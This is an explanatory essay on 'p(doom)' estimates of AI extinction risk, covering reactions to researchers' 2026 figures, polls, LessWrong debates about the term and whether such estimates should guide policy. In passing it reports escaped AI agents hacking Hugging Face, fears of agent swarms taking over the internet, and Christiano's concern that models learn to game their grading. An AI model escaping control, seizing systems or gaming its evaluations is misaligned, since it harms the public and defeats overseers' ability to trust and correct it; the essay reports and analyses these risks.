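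Hubinger volunteered his figure. He had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic and had posted for years on the Alignment Forum, where adding a rough probability to a claim is customary. So the most widely repeated estimate of AI doom came from inside the community. Coxon's post got more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios, and Hubinger's got more than 10 million, according to the BBC.

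Axios described AI researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. When someone in a lab gives a 10% p(doom), it can mean little more than that they are very uncertain about a technology without precedent. People outside the labs compared the number with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, and were horrified. Both readings are reasonable. Hubinger hadn't shown how he arrived at 10%, so readers couldn't tell whether he had calculated it or picked a round number to mean "worryingly likely".

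### Hinton and the spread of 10%

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he thought the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years was above 10%. He said that nobody knew how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Derbyshire repeated this back to him, and when he said yes, she replied, "Wow… oh my God." NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) included the clip. Hinton also thought it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

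The journalist brought up the figure given by Hubinger, Anthropic's researcher, and Hinton declined to reject it. Coverage of the interview could easily give the impression that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had arrived at the number independently. If the journalist had asked about 15%, he might well have called that not unreasonable too, since he had been giving 10 to 20% for two years.

Abroad, the Spanish-language news site Infobae reported in a headline that Hinton was speeding up his estimates of the extinction risk. He now expected trouble sooner, but his probability hadn't gone up. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer.

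Hubinger's deadline also changed as others repeated his estimate. He had said "within the next decade", meaning by about 2036, while Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", about six years sooner. A summary attached to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the estimate as more than 10% "this decade", although the article itself gives the correct period. Sam Altman told Fortune that running a 10% risk of "killing everybody by the end of the decade" was unacceptable. He may have been giving his own view, but his sentence combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

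The *Los Angeles Times* also traced the argument to Yudkowsky and the online forums of the 1990s. It reported the optimists' argument that fears about nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly came to nothing because people noticed the problems and fixed them. Optimists also argued that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things for it in the physical world, which would give people a chance to stop it. David Krueger, who now also runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told the paper that people were already handing AI more and more power, including decisions about whom to kill in war.

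Others suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that she was shocked but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

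This explanation fits Coxon badly, since he had just quit and was urging researchers to demand different conditions. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would be unlikely to raise the share price. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. That is one colleague's impression, and senior employees also have the most to gain if the company is seen as the responsible one. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

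### What companies and politicians did

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps, as LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) set them out:

- independent evaluators get permanent, employee-level access to the leading companies' systems
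- companies in democratic countries coordinate on shared safety standards
- countries cooperate internationally on the risks

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't explicitly commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Amodei said pacing didn't mean halting training. He wanted exemptions from US antitrust law so companies could coordinate, and he worried that if they held back and China didn't, China could dominate the world.

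Amodei gave reasons other than Hubinger's number for urging slower AI development. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in that attack could take over the entire internet. Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to ease off, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The uproar over the number came too late to explain the policy, though it probably affected the timing and perhaps how quickly rivals agreed.

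Much of the political activity also began before Coxon's post. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let Congress switch off models that threaten the public, dates from July. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the AI companies' chief executives in August asking them to pause, then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. After Coxon's post, he called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that week, on independent checks of AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, but legislators had written both before Coxon resigned.

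In London, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that these risks don't stop at national borders and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models. Anthropic had said the week before that it hadn't shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with testers outside the United States. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. None of these responses depended on whether the risk was 10% rather than 2% or 30%. Politicians took the figure mainly as a sign that people inside the industry were frightened.

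### What the polls can show

Pollsters had asked the public about the Center for AI Safety's statement long before September 2026. After Coxon's resignation, the polling company Public First asked Americans a different question for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results.

| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
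|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same statement | About 40% agreed |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |

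The 63% consists of 17% who called it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. At least a moderate risk was seen by 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters, a smaller gap than Trump's own position might suggest. Of all respondents, 48% agreed that AI is already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. About half thought the AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought such statements were marketing.

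The questions behind the 70% figure in 2023 and the 63% figure in 2026 are too different to show whether concern has fallen. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, as many people do with asteroids. The 2023 poll also covered only voters, while the 2026 poll covered all adults. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its question began from a statement that famous people had endorsed.

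The Politico poll can't be converted into a public p(doom) either. Public First offered words instead of percentages, and people may use "moderate" and "significant" for the same probability. The question also covered AI destroying humanity "eventually", with no ten-year limit, so some of the 17% who said "almost certain" may have been thinking of a very distant future.

To tell whether Coxon and Hubinger changed people's minds, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before they posted. Even then, any change might be due to the summer's hacks or Amodei's essay, which appeared the day before polling began. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers. People who disliked it for those reasons might also tell a pollster that it was dangerous. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who hadn't would help, although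 those who follow AI news closely probably differ in other ways.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gave no percentage for either claim.

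In November he went further, telling the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Christiano had once been unusually willing to give numbers, and in 2023 reporters turned his podcast remarks into two headlines with different percentages. In Toronto he gave no percentage for them to misquote, but his audience couldn't tell whether "high" meant 20% or 70%. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no date attached. Even if "high" meant only 22%, placing that risk within three years made the warning much more urgent.

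## The dispute over exchanging p(doom) figures

Some safety researchers refuse on principle to give a percentage like the one Christiano left out in Toronto. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He said he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers makes the numbers seem to matter more than they do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, quotes him alongside a longer complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

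The post's writer had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented p(doom), and was surprised to learn that he wished people would stop using it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, people invented p(doom) to trade instead. A reader told him that his 2022 post "Death with Dignity" had encouraged this by describing success in terms of remote odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the odds and never gave a figure for them. Another reader remembered people in the Bay Area annoying one another with the p(doom) question before "Death with Dignity" came out.

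Yudkowsky argues that few people have had enough practice with calibration or prediction markets to express a p(doom) meaningfully. He also thinks people may damage their own thinking by forcing a rough intuition into numerical form, so he avoids doing it himself. One commenter wanted a longer defense of this, because people can check whether several numbers are consistent. This check requires several numbers, so it doesn't work on a lone p(doom). Readers of Alexander Kruel's interviews noticed something odd about Nils Nilsson's 0.01% only because he had also said how likely he thought superhuman machines were.

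### What the figure refers to

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of 39 people's figures, from 0% to 99.999999%. The notes and references below the table show that some of the entries have little in common.

| Person | Figure | What the person was estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Doom if people create superintelligence |
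| Shane Legg | about 5–50% | Disaster within a year of human-level AI |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Any way that humans doom themselves in which AI plays a causal role |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover if transformative AI comes very soon |

Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a figure about five times as high as Hubinger's, but his figure assumes that superintelligence arrives and Hubinger's doesn't. Someone could agree with both men by giving superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of promptly killing everyone. The ten-year risk would then be 10%.

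The table dates Legg's answer to 23 May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the interview, but he gave it to Kruel in 2011. A reader could easily mistake it for a DeepMind founder's considered view after ChatGPT. The table also lists a range as Karnofsky's p(doom), though it wasn't exactly an estimate. He had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%, which was a complaint about other people's overconfidence.

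The rationalist writer Isaac King's first objection in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) was that the term is ambiguous. He listed four meanings and said there were about ten more: AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, we die shortly after AGI arrives, and we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. By his account, the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI ever kills us, however far in the future, while other people include nuclear war and climate change.

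The most detailed attack on the term is "P(doom) is a dumb meme", a 2026 LessWrong post by Max Harms, who has worked on alignment at MIRI since 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Harms has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. Because some people would survive, they give a p(doom) of about 0%. Harms also asked whether "this century" means the 74 years to 2100 or the next hundred.

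A reader of King's post imagined a conversation in which different definitions of doom cause a serious misunderstanding. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control to AI. Bob says his is 5%, so building AI is worth the risk, but he is counting only extinction. He thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and accepts that for the sake of progress. Alice leaves thinking that Bob expects people to keep control, when they both think people will probably lose it and disagree about whether that would be acceptable.

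Defenders usually reply that speakers can define the term as they go, for example by saying "the chance that all of us die within a generation of superintelligence" and then giving a number. Others pointed out that "I'm worried about AI" is just as vague, and nobody campaigns against saying that. Harms answered that he objects only to vague statements that sound precise. Listeners know they have learned very little from "I'm worried," but they don't realize they need to ask what a speaker meant by a p(doom) figure.

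When people use a clear definition of p(doom), they can more easily see what they disagree about. One participant in a tournament where forecasters and experts debated extinction risks found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined version of p(doom), but it showed him that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a similar effort by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who makes vague forecasts testable by defining the outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is not a useful test for forecasts of extinction, so Tetlock's new project also has AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

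Defining terms works much better in conversation than in print. A speaker can explain a number to the person who asked, but cannot control which words other people repeat.

### Beans in a jar

Harms's second objection is that people who exchange estimates may count the same opinion twice. He gave the example of guessing how many beans are in a jar. If many people guess independently, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error.

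Suppose the first person writes down a guess of 1,000 beans. The next is a Nobel-winning "godfather" of bean counting, an obvious joke about Hinton, who privately thinks there are 5,000. After seeing the first guess, he decides that 5,000 is probably too high and writes 3,000. The two written guesses average 2,000, but independent guesses would have averaged 3,000. The written average is lower because it counts the first person's opinion twice, once in their own guess and again in the godfather's.

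The godfather did nothing foolish. If the jar holds 3,000 beans, the written answer is right. Whoever averages the answers as if they were independent is the one making a mistake.

Experts on AI defer to one another in the same way, as Hinton did when he lowered his figure from over 50% to 10–20%. If nine experts independently put the risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 50%, their average is 9.5%. If the tenth then defers to the others and reports 15%, the average falls to 6%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The median is 5% in both cases, so surveys that report medians are less exposed to this error. Deference can also make a group look more united than it is. If all ten moved halfway toward their original average, it would stay at 9.5%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers would shrink from 45 percentage points to 22.5.

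Harms thinks that an average should use people's independent impressions, and that their all-things-considered estimates are better for predicting their behavior. In conversation, though, he usually wants to know what the other person has learned, more than either figure. Bayes' rule expresses this as a likelihood ratio. He described a pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99:1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, only because he has a gloomy temperament. Gloomer then hears about a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9:1. He now reports a p(doom) of 90%, even though the evidence he heard favors survival by 11 to 1.

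A cheerful person who started at odds of 1:99 and moved to 1:9 on bad news would have a p(doom) of 10%, although her evidence favors doom by 11 to 1. A listener who compared only the two figures would think that Gloomer had the bad news and she had the good news. If their evidence is independent, a listener who learned all of it should end up where he started, because the two ratios cancel.

A commenter objected that people can also step back from their own reasoning without deferring to others, by looking at comparable cases, such as what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals, or how the first governments with standing armies kept those armies from seizing power. Harms agreed that he had been a bit sloppy about this. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, concedes that people copy one another's estimates but argues that they would do so even if nobody stated a probability.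 That seems right, since people can pick up a mood as easily as a number. Stating figures may even help, because someone can give two, as Hinton did, and let listeners choose the one they need.

### Forecasting one's own choices

Yudkowsky also complained that people's estimates leave out what humanity does about AI, and he wanted estimates that assume a particular course of action. Harms also worried that a forecast can make people forget they have a choice. He asked readers how likely they were to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer could sensibly estimate that probability, but readers only have to decide whether to say the word.

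Stating a forecast can also change what happens. If Harms told his wife that they had an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she might doubt his commitment and answer with 14%, which would make him doubt hers. He thinks company heads and national leaders do something similar when they say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, because the rivals will reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't plan to slow down either.

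A low figure can also mislead when it depends on people intervening, because someone who hears only the number might conclude that nobody needs to intervene. Some people told Harms that their p(doom) was low because racing toward superintelligence would obviously be dangerous, and humanity isn't stupid enough to do it. The software engineer known as 15, whose entry in Wikipedia's table is under 1%, similarly reasons that people will always find ways to intervene.

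Harms had already argued about this with the podcast host Liron Shapira. When asked for his p(doom) in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms said he hated the term, then put the chance at between 80% and 95% if companies carry on as they are. Shapira said his own figure was only 50%, probably because he had already averaged over futures with and without a pause, which Harms told him not to do.

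The two figures are compatible. Suppose the risk is 85% if companies race ahead and 10% if they pause. A person who thinks there is a 53% chance that they race would give an overall figure of

0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.10 ≈ 0.50.

That person could accept Harms's view of the technology completely and still say 50%.

The standard reply is that one person's choices barely affect the outcome. A commenter estimated that his p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst things he could do, so he saw no problem in forecasting it. Another reader used to tell people it made no sense to give a probability that depends on your own actions. Someone then asked whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent, and he admitted this was a pretty good answer.

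Harms responded that people don't decide alone. Someone who gives up because one voter can't matter is reasoning the same way as thousands of similar people, who together matter a great deal. Others found this too optimistic, since even a person who devoted their life to an international agreement would only slightly change the chance of getting one. Another commenter thought forecasting and effort were separate, and gave the example of a high school football captain whose team faces top professionals. The captain should try everything to win, even though it would be foolish to expect a victory.

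I think the reply works for private decisions but not for public ones. A person deciding how much to save for retirement can treat humanity's response to AI as something to predict, but a government choosing that response needs to know how the risk differs between its options.

### A sign of membership

Yudkowsky's last objection was that people use p(doom) like a weird astrological sign, to describe who they are. King had argued much the same in 2024, writing that the term had become a password for people worried about existential risk, who celebrate when someone powerful uses it. He added that some of them give a high figure to show that they belong, which makes it harder to discuss the probability honestly. He recalled a Twitter joke that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could now be denied access to the effective altruists' cuddle pile.

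King also thought the term "p(doom)" was bad persuasion. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, and may reject both if they hear them together. Campaigners had warned the public about nuclear war and climate change without first teaching Bayesian probability. King suggested getting people used to numbers on harmless topics, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and telling general audiences that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

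King called his post "complete speculation" based on many arguments on Twitter. The events of September 2026 offer a rough test of his view. Jacob Coxon's post about "gambling with our lives", which gave no probability, got far more views than Hubinger's reply, but journalists kept repeating Hubinger's 10%. Plain language may have reached more people, while the number was easier to quote. The figure didn't stop the public from paying attention, though the comparison can't show whether it put some people off.

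One commenter objected to King that believing AI will probably kill everyone sets a person apart far more than the notation does, and gives opponents an easier target. King answered that people react more to familiar short phrases than to ideas. He noted that many people reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities. Another reader replied that they were one of those people, and that they wanted to slow AGI down before it kills everyone.

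Statements by the term's defenders lend King some support. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking employees of leading AI companies for their figure. If an employee's figure is under 1%, the writer concludes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". If it's 80%, the conversation can go straight to what the employee should do. This test would group a skeptic who had studied and rejected the arguments with people who don't know them. Another commenter described people at both ends of the scale who tell each other to ignore anyone whose number is too different. By 2026 these complaints were familiar enough that *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post about estimating such risks, opens with a promise not to repeat them.

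### What a rough answer can tell you

Shapira defended asking guests for a p(doom) in a comment on Harms's post. He granted that if everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to giving such an event a probability at all, and others say something like 0.1%, which he considers crazy.

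He reckoned that the answer gives him about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The arithmetic supports him. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning which side of the line a guest is on is worth

−(1/3) × log₂(1/3) − (2/3) × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Shapira thinks a person's p(doom) is important to know because the policies people favor often follow from it. He found a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, much easier to understand once Tegmark had given his figure as over 90% and Ball had given his as under 0.1%.

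Figures that far apart probably explain much of a policy disagreement, although people may also choose a number that suits the policy they already favor. Less extreme figures are more weakly linked to policy views. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover could be anywhere from 1 to 40%, and that the right response throughout that range is to pursue many safety measures at once. A writer on the EA Forum who puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6% agreed with him. Shapira's 10% line would separate that writer from people with higher estimates who favor the same approach.

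One commenter disliked p(doom) because it makes a meme of a very serious subject, but still saw one good argument for asking people for their estimates. According to the commenter, many people who work on AI safety are cheerful in person and never mention how dangerous they think the situation is. If someone asks them how large the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for a number usually gets them to say what they really think, and sometimes they think AI will probably kill the person asking.

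A p(doom) figure can lead to further discussion. On a late-2026 episode, *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira spent more than five minutes on the question with each of his two guests, who are podcasters and former Hollywood producers. Sophie thought that AI would kill people but wouldn't wipe out humanity, a distinction that a percentage alone would not have shown. The show also has a list of claims called the Doom Train. In *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?*, recorded at the Manifest 2026 forecasting conference, the show's producer polled the audience on p(doom), then went through eleven reasons for rejecting the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon, that smarter systems will be more moral, or that a superintelligence would spare us. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that people with the same number can have wildly different ideas of how AI will develop,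 since two people who both say 5% may reject the case for different reasons.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended p(doom) in an argument with Harms at the LessOnline conference. He accepted that the term was vague and unsophisticated, but said it was catchy enough to get people thinking about existential risk, which they would otherwise ignore. He asked whether Harms also objected to prediction markets on elections, which reduce a complicated question to one probability.

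Harms agreed that the term had probably made some people think about the danger, but he didn't accept that the choice was between p(doom) and silence. Other things had caught people's attention too, such as the scenario *AI 2027* and METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete. He generally likes prediction markets. An election market has an advantage over p(doom) because its rules define what counts as a win, and traders eventually find out who was right.

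Yudkowsky proposed instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters soon found this ambiguous too. They asked whether he meant a treaty, an American regulation or a decision by the heads of twenty laboratories. One wanted to know whether a policy that left a 10% chance of extinction would count as preventing it. Another compared this to objecting, when someone says a new hinge will fix a door, that it will only probably fix it. A third replied that a door is a much easier problem than the future, and imagined asking somebody in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. Yudkowsky's question makes people say what they would do, which p(doom) doesn't, but it is much harder to answer in casual conversation.

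### Who counts as a "doomer"?

People also disagree about what to call those with high figures. A post on the EA Forum objects that "doomer" turns a conclusion from evidence into an identity, and that people argue badly about anything tied to their identity. The word also sounds like "boomer", which younger people use dismissively. The writer had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so, but people at a party gave several different definitions. The post suggests "AI pessimist" for people who expect a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for people who think one is likely enough to worry about. It concedes that "doomer" might stop sounding derogatory, as "rat" has for rationalists.

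Some people who seem to fit the label "doomer" accept it, and others reject it. Shapira called himself an "AI doomer" in the title of an episode. Harms told him, "I am not a doomer and MIRI is not a doomer organization," although Harms's own estimate is 80 to 95%. He explained that he believes people can still choose not to build superintelligence. By "doomer" he evidently means someone who has given up, while many others use it for anyone who thinks the danger is large.

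King had warned that critics would treat "doomers" as one group and dismiss all of them when one made a bad argument. The psychologist Gary Marcus comes close to doing this in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He begins with a post by Tegmark that he admits may not represent everyone, then blames doomers in general for helping the AI companies by insisting that AGI was near. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomer community's predictions have been wrong almost without exception and compares its methods to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction. Mock's claim about the predictions was hard to defend by the autumn of 2026, after AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face. Marcus's argument that warnings can serve as free advertising doesn't depend on that claim, and some of the people he criticizes share his worry.

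Other writers use "doomer" without much hostility. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the "doomer" camp, while telling general readers that some smart people take the danger seriously and others call it nonsense. But the word "camp" implies that a person is either in or out. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, once told a conference-goer that people by default treat a question like this as having only two answers, so a public argument over where in a range the risk lies could have been a lot worse.

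## Whether the estimates should guide public decisions

A p(doom) figure starts to affect other people when a government spends money or restricts companies because of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no government should do so. They accepted that people can give probabilities for one-time events, and largely agreed with Scott Alexander's defense of the practice, but objected to basing public policy on these particular estimates. They republished the essay in 2026, after p(doom) had reached the headlines, because they thought the new figures were no more rigorous than the old ones.

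They start from the principle that when a democratic government limits people's freedom, it owes them reasons that a reasonable person couldn't simply reject. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would hurt people and companies that benefit from such models. A minister who acts on a forecast of extinction therefore has to explain the forecast, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby.

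Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right: point to similar past cases, derive it from a theory, or ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

### Past cases, theories and judgment

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who identified superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference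 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

They are right that no past case yields a usable percentage. But they also say that nobody would believe an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years without evidence. An alien landing has no reference class either, and readers still know that 80% is far too high. Judgment can rule out some figures for an unprecedented event, even if it can't choose between 1% and 5%.

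Astronomers have a good theory for estimating the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have assumed that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control the AI. Joe Carlsmith's six steps organize the problem well, but a person still has to guess the probability of each step.

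The remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the forecaster, but forecasters disagree enormously. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of 100 or more. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

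### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under Brier scoring, F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better record than G. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

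The trillion depends on F and G forecasting different events, so that most of the gap between their scores comes from luck. Entrants in a tournament answer the same questions, and then most of the luck cancels. When the true probability is p and G says 1%, F's expected advantage is (0.01 − p)². Across all questions the average advantage is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, with a variance of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. The number of questions needed is roughly

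1.645² × (3.3 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 80,000.

Asking only about rare events is quicker still. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. They still can't show that someone who forecasts floods and coups well also forecasts AI extinction well, so a weaker form of the objection remains.

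Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic scoring rule pushes forecasts up, because the score of someone who gives 0% to an event that happens can never recover. They note that the rule rewards people for reporting the average of the risks they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001% should report about 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value may be closer to what we mean by a belief. But 3.4% is the correct figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it is the overall chance of the disaster.

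They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to prove their case. This argument is about who carries the burden of proof and is not evidence that the risk is small.

### Acting without a number

In the Doom Debates episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira accused Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. This is unfair, because they accept that unique events can be given probabilities. A better reply is that a government can't avoid relying on an estimate, because a decision not to act also rests on an assumption about the risk.

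Suppose a safety rule would cost each person $100 and halve their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.002%, because half of 0.002% of $10 million is $100. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is behaving as if the risk were lower than that. If it rejects the rule because it doubts the rule would work or because it values the freedom the rule would take away, it should give that as its reason.

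Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it can't settle whether to pause AI development, which might be wise if the risk is 10% and foolish if it is 0.001%. They oppose restricting development, which they say is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also thought policies should be required to help if the risk turns out to be high.

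Even Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough figure in mind. After Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for them to be comfortable using that label. That implies a threshold of about 0.015%, which is above the break-even point in the example.

Governments can make more progress by first asking what probability would change their decision. A doctoral student in risk analysis recommends this in a post on Marcus's newsletter, since people in policy care about p(doom) mainly because a higher figure justifies larger sacrifices. Many official frameworks already contain such thresholds. According to IDM, they treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", which would normally make reducing the risk compulsory. The panel of 272 experts put 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk above that threshold,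 and five stayed above it even after cost-effective precautions. The panel also counted disasters far smaller than extinction, so a government following these frameworks would have reason to act without settling how likely extinction is.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a harder problem. To judge a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the risk. For asteroids, the government can start from the risk if people do nothing. The reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because it poses no risk unless people build it, and the companies that build it also work on controlling it, since customers want products that obey them. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless for this purpose. That goes too far, because forecasters can still compare two futures described in detail, and some have begun to do so.

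### What survival can tell us

Waiting won't settle the argument soon. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and another puts it at 1%, and both think it is the same every year. The first gives humanity a 0.9^(1/10) = 98.95% chance of surviving any one year, and the second gives it 0.99^(1/10) = 99.90%. When a year passes and people are still here, the evidence favors the second person by a ratio of

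0.9990 ÷ 0.9895 ≈ 1.01.

Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favor the second by 50.2% to 49.8%. A decade of survival gives a ratio of 1.1, which moves them only to 52.4%. A ratio of ten to one would take about 240 years of survival. Quiet years are even weaker evidence against the estimate of someone who thinks the danger begins only when a superintelligence exists.

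### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

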